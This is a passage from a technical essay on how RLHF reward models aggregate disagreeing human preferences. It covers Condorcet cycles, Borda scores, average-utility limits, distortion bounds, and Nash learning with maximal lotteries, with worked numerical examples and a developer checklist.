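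- The weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, so no response becomes overwhelmingly better or worse than the others as the list grows.

When all rankings are equally likely, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Dividing a longer list into separate groups of three gives each group an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300.

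Under these assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also shrinks as the list of responses grows, but more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n for a list of n responses, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a list four times as long has about half the chance of containing one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model very probably cannot capture human preferences. That goes further than the theorem supports, because of what the Luce model implies about the population. They show that drawing a ranking from this model is equivalent to giving each response a random score from an exponential distribution and sorting the scores. Taking minus the logarithm of those scores turns each one into the logarithm of the response's weight plus a Gumbel disturbance, and the disturbances are independent and identically distributed. That is the kind of noise for which reward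 learning ranks responses correctly. Across the whole population, the win rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and there is no cycle. The cycles come from asking only a few people. (If all the weights are equal, every pair splits 50–50 in the population, and there is no best response to miss.)

So the theorem is a good reason to distrust majorities from a panel of three or five raters on a long list of responses, but it doesn't suggest that the population's preferences are cyclic. Populations with real cycles look more like the 40/35/25 example, where groups of raters share a whole pattern of preferences. The Luce model leaves out such groups, and a larger panel would only confirm the kind of cycle they produce.

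With three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. This is a useful baseline, but real raters are not equally likely to be divided in each of these ways. If most of them recognise a bad response as bad, cycles will be rarer.

### Measured rates of cycles

Several papers have counted cycles in preference data for language models, mostly using judges other than human raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers to questions and found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For comparison, a judge who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. These figures measure how often a single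 judge is inconsistent, but a Condorcet cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) comes closer to voting, but the voters are evaluation metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the candidates are language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. That number is high partly because a subject counted as cyclic if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three models.

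*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) construct their own preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of each response on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They compare response A with B on one criterion and B with C on another, choosing the comparisons so that they form a cycle. This is a fair way to test whether a model can learn cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show how common those preferences are.

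*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) suggests that most observed preference cycles are noise, since removing them improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. That could well be right for evaluators that contradict themselves. But if a benchmark scores systems against a single ranking, removing cycles may raise scores whether or not the cycles were noise, so the improvement is weak evidence about prompts on which raters disagree.

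None of these numbers measures how often human raters' preferences form Condorcet cycles. Liu and colleagues cite work by Kurrild-Klitgaard from 2001 as evidence that cyclic preferences occur in real data, but an example doesn't show how common they are. To measure that, a developer needs a fairly large panel of raters to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, because a small one can get the majority wrong. If 60% of the population prefers C to A, a panel of 25 will show a majority for A about 15% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time.

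Small panels also produce cycles by chance, so a raw count of them can be misleading. A developer can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the data, simulate panels of the same size from it, and count the cycles in the simulated votes. Those cycles all come from sampling, because the fitted model's preferences are never cyclic. Only clearly more cycles in the real votes than in the simulated ones would suggest that the raters' preferences are cyclic.

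### Training recovers the majorities

Even if the majorities are consistent, the reward model may not match them. The 55/45 example has no cycle, so rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would agree with every majority, but ordinary training puts B first. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences, with three raters against two, to show that standard RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

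Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which one response has the highest average utility and beats each alternative by majority vote, but the trained reward model ranks another first. Response J has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. K has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom give J a 0. L has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6 for J, 2.8 for K and 2 for L. J is preferred to K by 60% of raters and to L by 60%, and K is preferred to L by 90%, so each majority favours the response with the higher average utility. But K's Borda score is 0.60 and J's is 0.57, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The reward model therefore ranks K first, and a developer who checked for majority cycles would not detect the problem because there are none.

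This can't happen if exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, which Xiao and colleagues assume in explaining the practical success of RLHF. Different raters may still judge different pairs, and even one person's answers may form a cycle. Under this assumption, the fitted rewards rank a response first if it wins all its recorded comparisons, and they reproduce any ranking that agrees with all the recorded judgements.

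When each pair of responses has one label, the rewards order the responses by how many comparisons each wins. If a ranking of n responses agrees with every label, the first response wins n − 1 comparisons, the second n − 2, and so on down to 0, so sorting by wins returns the ranking.

Both this result and the proof by Liu and colleagues that rewards almost always fail to represent majorities hold, although they seem to conflict. The same five researchers wrote both papers. The apparent conflict arises partly because the papers use "majority" differently. Liu and colleagues count the votes of a whole panel on each pair, while Xiao and colleagues treat the one assigned rater's answer as the majority. The results also concern different steps. Xiao and colleagues show that training finds a consistent ranking if the labels contain one, and Liu and colleagues show that panel majorities seldom contain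 one when the list of responses is long.

When each pair has only one label, the labels also often fail to form a consistent ranking. If raters are evenly split on every pair and a different rater judges each one, the labels for n responses are consistent with probability n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is 75% for three responses, 38% for four and 2% for six. Xiao and colleagues support their assumption with OpenAI's account of a data collection in which each rater ranked between four and nine responses. If a single rater ranks the whole list, the labels are always consistent, but the "majority" label for each pair is just that rater's preference. For the poem, a reward model fitted to one random rater's full ranking would put A first 55% of the time and B first 45%.

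The result is therefore useful mainly where raters nearly agree. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the best response to each alternative, and a different rater judges each pair. The best response then has an 86% chance of winning all its recorded comparisons if there are four responses, and a 66% chance if there are nine. With a 55% majority, those chances drop to 17% and under 1%. A developer can estimate how often the single labels match the majority preference by having a larger panel judge a sample of the pairs.

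### The developer has openly adopted the rule

The remaining justification needs no assumption about noise or cycles. A developer can define the best response as the one with the highest average win rate against a stated pool of responses, among a stated group of raters. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from that pool then gives the highest reward to the response that is best by that definition.

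Taking the highest-reward response is a Bayes decision under the following loss. Suppose we draw a rater at random and a response z at random from the pool. Output y has a loss of 1 if the rater prefers z, 0 if the rater prefers y, and 1/2 for a tie. The expected loss is 1 − Borda(y), so the highest-reward response has the lowest expected loss. In the poem example, that response is B. In the 40/35/25 example, it is also B, which has an average win rate of 55% against the other two responses, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. B is not a Condorcet winner in either example.

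Whether that loss matters depends on the pool. If the pool consists of what the current system writes, the Borda score is the chance that a random rater will prefer the new output to the old one, and a company deciding whether to release an update has good reason to want a high score. If the pool is whatever mixture of responses happened to be in the training data, a high score is much harder to defend as a goal, because the person who posted the poem sees one set of comments and doesn't care how they would have compared with a padded version.

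Any voting rule can be justified by some noise model, so a justification that a developer finds after seeing the output is worth very little. Before fitting anything, the developer should write down the raters, the response pool, how much each rater counts and whether training uses individual or majority labels. It also helps to work through a few small examples first. Adopting average win rate, for instance, means accepting in advance that B is an acceptable answer to the poem prompt even though 55% of raters prefer A, and that adding more padded responses to the pool may legitimately change the winner.

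Stating the rule doesn't make it fair, but it lets the 55% object to a choice that somebody made and can revise, which is better than telling them that the output is optimal.

### A checklist

A developer can go through these steps separately for each kind of prompt, after removing ratings that are clearly mistakes.

1. **Write down what "best" means.** The options covered here are the highest average utility, a majority over every alternative, and the highest average win rate against a named pool.
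2. **If it means average utility,** look for triples of responses that violate strong stochastic transitivity. If there are clear violations, don't infer average utility from the rewards. If there are none, look for separate evidence that raters' deviations are about as large for one response as for another.
3. **If it means majority support,** have a large panel judge every pair among the leading responses. Check that one of them beats all the others, and then that the reward model actually ranks it first. If the votes form a cycle, compare the number of cycles with simulated panels, and enlarge the panel before concluding that no majority winner exists.
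4. **If it means average win rate,** refit the rewards after removing near-duplicates and after changing the mix of responses. If the winner changes, the choice of pool needs its own justification.
5. **Test the reward model on pairs where nearly all raters agree.** Frequent mistakes there mean that the model hasn't learned the ranking that the previous steps rely on.
6. **If the chosen meaning fails its check,** don't describe the highest-reward response as optimal. Use a different decision rule, or ask the user which kind of response they want.

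## Choosing for the highest average utility

To pick the response with the highest average utility, a developer needs to know how much raters value each response relative to the others, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. A comparison records only which response a rater prefers. Both utility tables below fit the 55/45 example, because in each table the majority ranks the responses A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

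| First table | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% who want bluntness | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 45% who dislike harshness | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |

| Second table | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% who want bluntness | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 45% who dislike harshness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average utility | 0.595 | 0.245 | 0.09 |

In the first table, the majority likes B almost as much as A, so B is the better choice. In the second, the majority strongly prefers A and the minority cares little which response is chosen, so A is better. If raters always choose the response they value more, both populations answer every comparison identically, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more comparisons.

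Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the second table, the minority's values become 0, 1 and 0.5, which gives B a higher average than A, 0.56 to 0.55.

### A majority with little at stake

The college-admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has the same structure. The high-income majority only slightly prefers answers that leave out the Pell Grant, but for a low-income student, knowing about it may determine whether college is affordable.

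Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and each loses 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains g units. The average change in utility is 0.2g − 0.8, so mentioning the grant raises average utility if g is above 4. But if customers always choose the answer they value more, they will split 80–20 against mentioning the grant whether g is 0.1 or 100, and the reward model will learn to give the answer without it a higher score.

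Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by rewriting a response's Borda score as an average of percentiles, one per rater. Each percentile is the response's position among that rater's utilities for all the responses in the pool. A response that is slightly better than the rest and one that changes a student's life can both be at the top of a rater's list, and would then count the same. If a rater finds most responses middling and a few very good or very bad, percentiles give the extremes less weight than average utility would.

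### What inconsistent answers reveal

Raters who sometimes choose the response they value less provide some information about strength of preference. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, so that rater i prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(η · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))),

where η is how decisively raters follow their utilities. With η = 5, a rater who values one response 1 higher than another picks it 99% of the time, and a rater with a gap of 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins against B is then 35% under the first table and 66% under the second. If raters compare all pairs equally often, an ordinary reward model ranks B first under the first table and A first under the second, which is correct both times. With η = 50, raters almost never depart from their rankings, and B comes first under both tables.

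Even when raters choose inconsistently, their comparisons don't determine average utility, because the logistic curve flattens out as the utility gap between two responses grows. Increasing a rater's gap from 0 to 0.1 changes the win rate more than increasing it from 0.9 to 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can always learn the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the utility gap. This extends the earlier result for raters who always choose the response they value more.

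According to Halpern and colleagues, the exception is when the win rate is linear in the utility gap. The population's win rate would then depend only on the average gap, so comparisons would be enough to find the output with the highest average utility. Nobody has a good reason to expect raters to behave this way across the whole range of utilities, though linearity is a fair approximation if all the gaps are small.

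### How much average utility a rule can lose

A rule may still do reasonably well without finding the best response every time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a rule's distortion, which is the largest value, over all populations, of

(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of the rule's output).

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 means that it sometimes achieves only a third of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that raters follow personal Bradley–Terry models with the same η (they call it β), and that data are unlimited. The bounds depend on

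k = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. It is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of zero, divided by the curve's average slope between gaps of 0 and 1, so it measures how much the curve flattens.

If each rater judges one pair, no rule can guarantee a distortion below k when the list of responses is long. The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits 50–50. For η = 10, suppose 4.8% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences for the special response balance the many weak ones against it. Its average utility is about 0.048, five times that of any other response, but no rule can identify it from the comparisons more reliably than a random pick would.

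If each rater makes two or more comparisons, a rule could in principle look for patterns in each person's answers. The same bound still applies to any rule that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses to every other response by majority. Most standard rules, including Borda, meet this condition. In the proof, Gölz and colleagues shift the win rates slightly so that the response with the highest average utility loses every majority vote.

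Borda's distortion is at most k². The proof compares the Borda winner with the best response through the average response in the pool. The winner's Borda score is at least one half, so its average utility is at least 1/k of the pool's. Comparing the winner's Borda score with that of the best response adds a second factor of k. Gölz and colleagues also show that for large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, which is twice the minimum for any rule, so its exact value lies between about η and order η². A method that chooses between responses at random achieves the minimum, k.

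| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee (k) | Upper bound for Borda (k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion increases as raters become more decisive, because their answers then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

### Why staying near a base model can make things worse

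The bounds for Borda apply if training can move the policy all the way to the top-scoring response. In practice, a penalty or limit keeps the policy close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard RLHF can then grow exponentially in η.

This example, based on their proof, uses η = 5 and three responses, X, Y and Z. For 97% of raters, X is worth 0.2, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. The other 3% value only Y, at 1. The average utilities are 0.194 for X, 0.03 for Y and 0.97 for Z. Suppose Z makes up 99% of the responses the developer draws for comparison. The rewards for X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z, which is 3.2% of the time for X and 3.6% for Y. So Y gets a higher reward than X, although raters would choose X over Y 71% of the time.

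This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z. But if the base model almost never writes Z and writes X and Y equally often, a policy that must stay close to it can only shift probability between X and Y. Training then favours Y, which has less than a sixth of X's average utility. The loss occurs because the scores were learned by comparing responses in one set but are used to choose among those in another.

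Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the comparison data come from the base model itself, so that this mismatch cannot arise. Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which suggests a more favourable conclusion in at least some settings.

The distortion has no upper limit for a given η if the developer selects pairs jointly rather than drawing both responses independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote between them. Chatbot Arena uses the same Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

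### What the worst case leaves out

A distortion bound holds for every population, but it doesn't measure how much utility a rule loses on a typical prompt. The ratio can also misrepresent the size of a loss. In the 50–50 example, the best response is five times as good as the others, but guessing wrong lowers average utility by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing A under the first poem table lowers it by 0.395, about ten times as much, even though the ratio there is only 1.7. The ratio also depends on where the scale puts zero. If we add 1 to every utility in the 50–50 example, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.04, although nobody's preferences have changed.

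Shirali and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary disagreements, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer. Changing the pool of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 (9% of all the questions). One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda ranked the third of four options first, although each group ranked it second or third, while average utility favoured "not at all likely".

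That suggests Borda's top choice is often stable, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model that turned survey shares into utilities. Survey answers also differ from responses to a prompt, because people were describing themselves and nobody had to live with the option that another group chose.

### Collecting information about strength of preference

The most direct remedy is to ask raters how much they value each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to raters' utilities with squared loss recovers the average utility, even without information about who the raters are. This works because the mean minimizes squared loss. In practice, raters give scores rather than utilities, and one person's 4 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 3.

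Developers can also collect two comparisons from each rater. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies a model in which every rater has a hidden vector of weights on the features of a response. One comparison per rater identifies the average vector, but not how much the vectors vary. Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution. The model assumes that every rater's vector has the same length, which means that nobody cares more than anybody else overall. The result is therefore consistent with the impossibility theorem, and it would not help to decide between the two poem tables.

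The second comparison helps a developer avoid responses that some people love and others hate, because it can distinguish indifferent raters from firmly divided ones.

Asking raters to pick the best of three responses reveals how their preferences are correlated. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But when asked for the best of three, nobody in this population picks Y, whereas a third of raters would if all six rankings were equally common. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify such correlations, while best-of-three choices can. Best-of-three choices still don't directly measure how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. For example, under both poem tables, 55% of perfectly decisive raters would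 pick A as the best of three and 45% would pick B.

Response times could distinguish between the two tables. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide, so larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. Under the first table, raters who want bluntness would hesitate between A and B while the others would decide quickly, and under the second the opposite would happen. The paper shows that response times can be used to recover the population's average preference even when raters are anonymous. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although doing so would take little effort.

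This seems worth trying, but how long a rater takes to answer depends partly on reading speed when the text is long. A slow reader would look indifferent, and so would everyone who had to read the padding in C. Developers would need to separate reading time from decision time before treating a quick answer as a sign of strong preference.

### Using rater identifiers in training

If the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person, training can partly correct for differences between raters. Let m be the average utility gap between two responses and V the variance of that gap across raters, on a scale where η = 1. Shirali and colleagues approximate the win rate as

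σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training in effect uses only the first term.

Estimating V requires two answers from the same rater. Let J₁ be the probability that a rater picks y over y′ in both of two separate judgements, and J₂ the probability that the rater picks y in the first and y′ in the second. The ordinary win rate is J₁ + J₂, and the variance between raters in their chance of picking y is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Dividing this variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope at m gives an estimate of V. Raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn these joint probabilities from each rater's answers to different prompts.

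The variance estimate can be much too low when some raters feel strongly. In the Pell Grant example with gaps of −1 and 6, raters favour mentioning the grant in 41% of comparisons, and the true variance is 7.84. The formula gives about 1.5, because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps and so understates the low-income students' strong preference. The corrected fit would still leave the grant out. In a small synthetic experiment, Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than the one they derived in theory worked better, and this underestimate may be one reason.

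They also propose a method that is exact under the Bradley–Terry model. One rater of each type judges every pair, and training uses only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds of agreeing on y rather than y′ depend on the sum of the types' utility gaps. Suppose there are two equally common types with gaps of 2 and −1. The two raters both choose y 24% of the time and both choose y′ 9% of the time. The ratio of the unrounded figures is 2.72, or e¹, which matches the total gap of 1.

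This method may leave most of the data unused. Here, the two types disagree on 68% of occasions. In the poem example with perfectly decisive raters, the two types would never agree on A against B, so the method would learn nothing about that choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly on the labels can use pairs on which the types disagree and still be sure of finding the best policy. A developer can avoid this limit by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but that requires enough data on every type and a common scale for the scores.

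Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average utility, and the agreement method raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains probably overstate the practical benefit, because the researchers redrew the simulated raters' answers until all three agreed, so no pair was discarded. Real raters who disagree can't keep answering until they happen to agree.

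### Objections to average utility

Even if a developer could measure strength of preference, average utility might not be the right goal. One objection is that we can't compare what a loss means to two different people. Methods that infer strength from consistency assume that all raters have the same η. A careful rater with mild preferences can then look the same as a careless rater with strong ones.

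The choice often doesn't require a precise comparison, which partly answers the objection. In the first poem table, B remains better unless each unit of the majority's utility counts for more than 8.2 units of the minority's. In the second, A remains better unless each unit of the minority's utility counts for more than 4.9 units of the majority's. A developer can report the range of ratios over which the choice holds, and treat the choice as unsettled if reasonable people would disagree about whether the true ratio falls inside it. Majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, since it gives mild and desperate preferences the same weight.

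Shirali and colleagues also argue for averages over other ways to combine utilities. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes neither its choices nor which response has the highest average. But a developer who instead picks the response whose worst-off group does best would pick B under the first table, and would switch to A if 1 were added to all the minority's utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that only averages, possibly weighted, avoid such dependence on arbitrary constants.

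The argument is persuasive if comparisons are the only evidence, but weaker if there is a meaningful zero point, such as the level below which a response harms someone. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Another objection is that raters will exaggerate. If raters report utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the majority in the first table can make A win if slightly under 80% of them claim that B is worth 0 instead of 0.9. Each rater in the 55% majority then gains 0.1, and each in the 45% minority loses 1. Raters can manipulate comparisons too. Under Borda, about two thirds of the majority could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B. Raters could also easily manipulate response times once they knew that a fast click counted for more.

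*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a solution from auction theory. Each rater assigns probabilities to the responses to show how much they like each one. The developer then sets costs so that nobody can gain by misreporting, assuming that raters care only about those costs and how close the combined opinion is to their own. This could work for a paid panel, where a cost might be a deduction from the fee. It is harder to imagine imposing costs on ordinary users, and the same cost would deter some people much more than others.

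Maximising average utility could also let a small group with extreme preferences decide what everyone gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be quite dangerous, even though they criticise Borda for neglecting low-income students. Limiting the utility scale reduces the risk. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a group with 5% of the raters can prevail only if the others would lose less than about 0.053 each on average. But such a limit reduces the influence of students who need financial aid as well as that of fanatics. Someone has to judge which strong preferences deserve their full weight, and neither comparisons nor response times contain that information.

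## Choosing at random between responses when no majority winner exists

Without evidence of how strongly raters feel, a developer may fall back on majority votes. In the 40/35/25 example, these form a cycle (65% prefer A to B, 75% B to C and 60% C to A), so whichever response the system outputs, a majority prefers another. The system can instead draw the response at random, with probabilities chosen so that, on average, no more than half the raters prefer any given alternative to the response drawn. Social choice theorists call these probabilities a maximal lottery.

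### Solving the cycle by hand

The calculation starts from majority margins. The margin of one response over another is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

Imagine a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick. The player whose response has the majority wins the margin from the other player. Someone who always picks A will lose 0.20 per round to an opponent who picks C, and always picking B or C can lose even more. A maximal lottery is the mixture p with the best worst case:

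p* = argmax over p of min over z of Σ over y of p(y) · M(y, z),

where M(y, z) is the margin of y over z. Both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can guarantee more than zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each can guarantee exactly zero, and a computer can find the probabilities quickly by linear programming. Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later studied it in detail.

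In a three-way cycle, the best mixture breaks even against all three responses. Writing a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C, this gives

- against A: −0.30b + 0.20c = 0, so c = 1.5b
- against C: −0.20a + 0.50b = 0, so a = 2.5b

The probabilities add up to 1, so 5b = 1, and the lottery picks A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. Its expected margin against B is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.3 = 0. The lottery therefore ties with every response, which guarantees it a win rate of 50%. Always giving A guarantees only 40%, because C beats it, and the figures are 35% for B and 25% for C.

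In the 55/45 example, A has a margin of 0.10 over both B and C. Any mixture that sometimes gives B or C loses to A on average, so the maximal lottery always gives A. The same argument applies whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

Once a loss and a set of probabilities are fixed, a random draw can't have a lower expected loss than the best single response, because its expected loss is an average over the responses in the draw. Randomising is therefore not a Bayes decision in the usual sense. The maximal lottery instead guards against not knowing which responses people will compare the output with. It maximises the lowest win rate over all possible pools of responses, whereas the Borda rule maximises the average win rate against one pool. If that pool contained 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, all three Borda scores would be 0.50, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the responses equal rewards.

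### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* applies this idea to policies. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of raters who prefer one to the other. Unlike a single score, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a finite list of responses to one prompt, the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this and extend it to raters who are indifferent, provided that such raters pick either response equally often.

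The "opponent" in practice is usually the policy itself. The version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares each response with the others, and the response's average win rate becomes its reward.
3. A reinforcement learning step makes high-reward responses more likely.

A response's reward therefore changes as the policy changes. In the 40/35/25 example, C has the highest reward while the policy mostly writes A. Once the policy mostly writes C, B has the highest reward, and once it mostly writes B, A does again. Because the policy can cycle in this way, this algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the initial policy, and proves that the final policy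 then converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible stability problem in simple self-play, and addresses it with a proximal point method, which limits how far each update moves the policy.

Developers usually add a penalty for leaving the base model, as in standard RLHF. Halpern and colleagues give the resulting objective as

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_base),

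where τ is the weight on the penalty, like 1/β in standard RLHF. This game always has exactly one equilibrium, but a Condorcet winner no longer takes all the probability. Suppose that in the 55/45 example the base model writes A, B and C equally often. With τ = 0.1, the trained policy writes A about 55% of the time, B 41% and C 4%. The resemblance to the raters' 55–45 split is a coincidence, since with τ = 0.01 the share of A rises to about 99%.

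Without the penalty, this is the randomised method that achieves the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee. With the penalty, the guarantee still holds if we compare the policy only with others that stay at least as close to the base model.

### Comparisons with standard training

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted it to choose a favourite colour from a short list. For each population of simulated raters, they generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and one rater each time. They then trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with Nash learning.

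| Simulated raters | Standard RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five, with green removed from the list | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| One each of red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green | Green every time | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The five raters in the first row have the same pattern as the 55/45 example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Standard RLHF picked the Borda winner and Nash learning picked the Condorcet winner, as the theory predicts. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so the choice of green was arbitrary.

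These results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about open-ended text. The Nash learning runs used the exact vote shares from the dataset instead of a learned preference model, and neither method had a base-model penalty. The cycle is also a weak test because the researchers made 10% of each Nash training batch a uniform sample of the colours and rewarded the policy for varied output. Both measures push the policy toward equal shares, which is also the correct answer for the cycle. A population like the 40/35/25 example would have been more informative because its solution, 50/20/30, is unequal.

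Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude that maximal lotteries are unaffected by irrelevant options. This means that removing an option doesn't change which of two given lotteries over the remaining options the group prefers. In a cycle, however, it can change the probabilities in the maximal lottery. Removing C from the 40/35/25 example would raise A from 50% to 100% and lower B from 20% to zero.

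The cited evidence on real text comes from two earlier papers on summarisation, including the original work on Nash learning. In both, Nash methods did better than standard RLHF when a language model, PaLM 2, judged the outputs. This is encouraging about general quality, but a single judge can't show how a method handles disagreement among people. The measure also somewhat favours Nash learning, which trains for pairwise win rate.

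*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that the two methods will often give similar results. It compares Nash learning with a new method that starts from a response by the base model and repeatedly replaces it with another draw, favouring draws that raters prefer to the current response. The paper proves that if a single score almost fits the preferences, the first round of either method nearly reproduces standard RLHF. The second round makes the main correction for what the score misses, and later rounds add little. So where raters mostly agree on a ranking, a developer who can run only two rounds may get most of the benefit. The result doesn't cover the 55/45 example, which has no cycle but has win rates that no set of scores can fit.

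### When the mix of raters changes

Near a tie, a small change in who the raters are can greatly change a maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for lotteries over language models, which follow the same mathematics as lotteries over responses. In its example, English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers split the same way on the first two pairs but prefer Model 3 to Model 1, also by 80% to 20%.

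If 51% of the raters speak English, Model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability. If 49% do, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery gives Models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each and Model 2 the remaining 1%. A shift of two percentage points in the share of English speakers therefore raises Model 3's probability from zero to almost half. The preprint describes maximal lotteries as highly sensitive to such differences, while the abstract of the ICML version of *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* says only that they can be. The weaker claim is more accurate, because the same shift would change nothing if 90% of the raters spoke English.

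Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate across all rival models and a range of possible populations. The developer sets ρ, the largest share of the population's weight that could move between groups. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, it allows for every possible mix of groups, including a population made up of only one. In the example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery selects Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third.

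| Lottery over Models 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| 67%, 33%, 0% (robust) | 40% | 40% |

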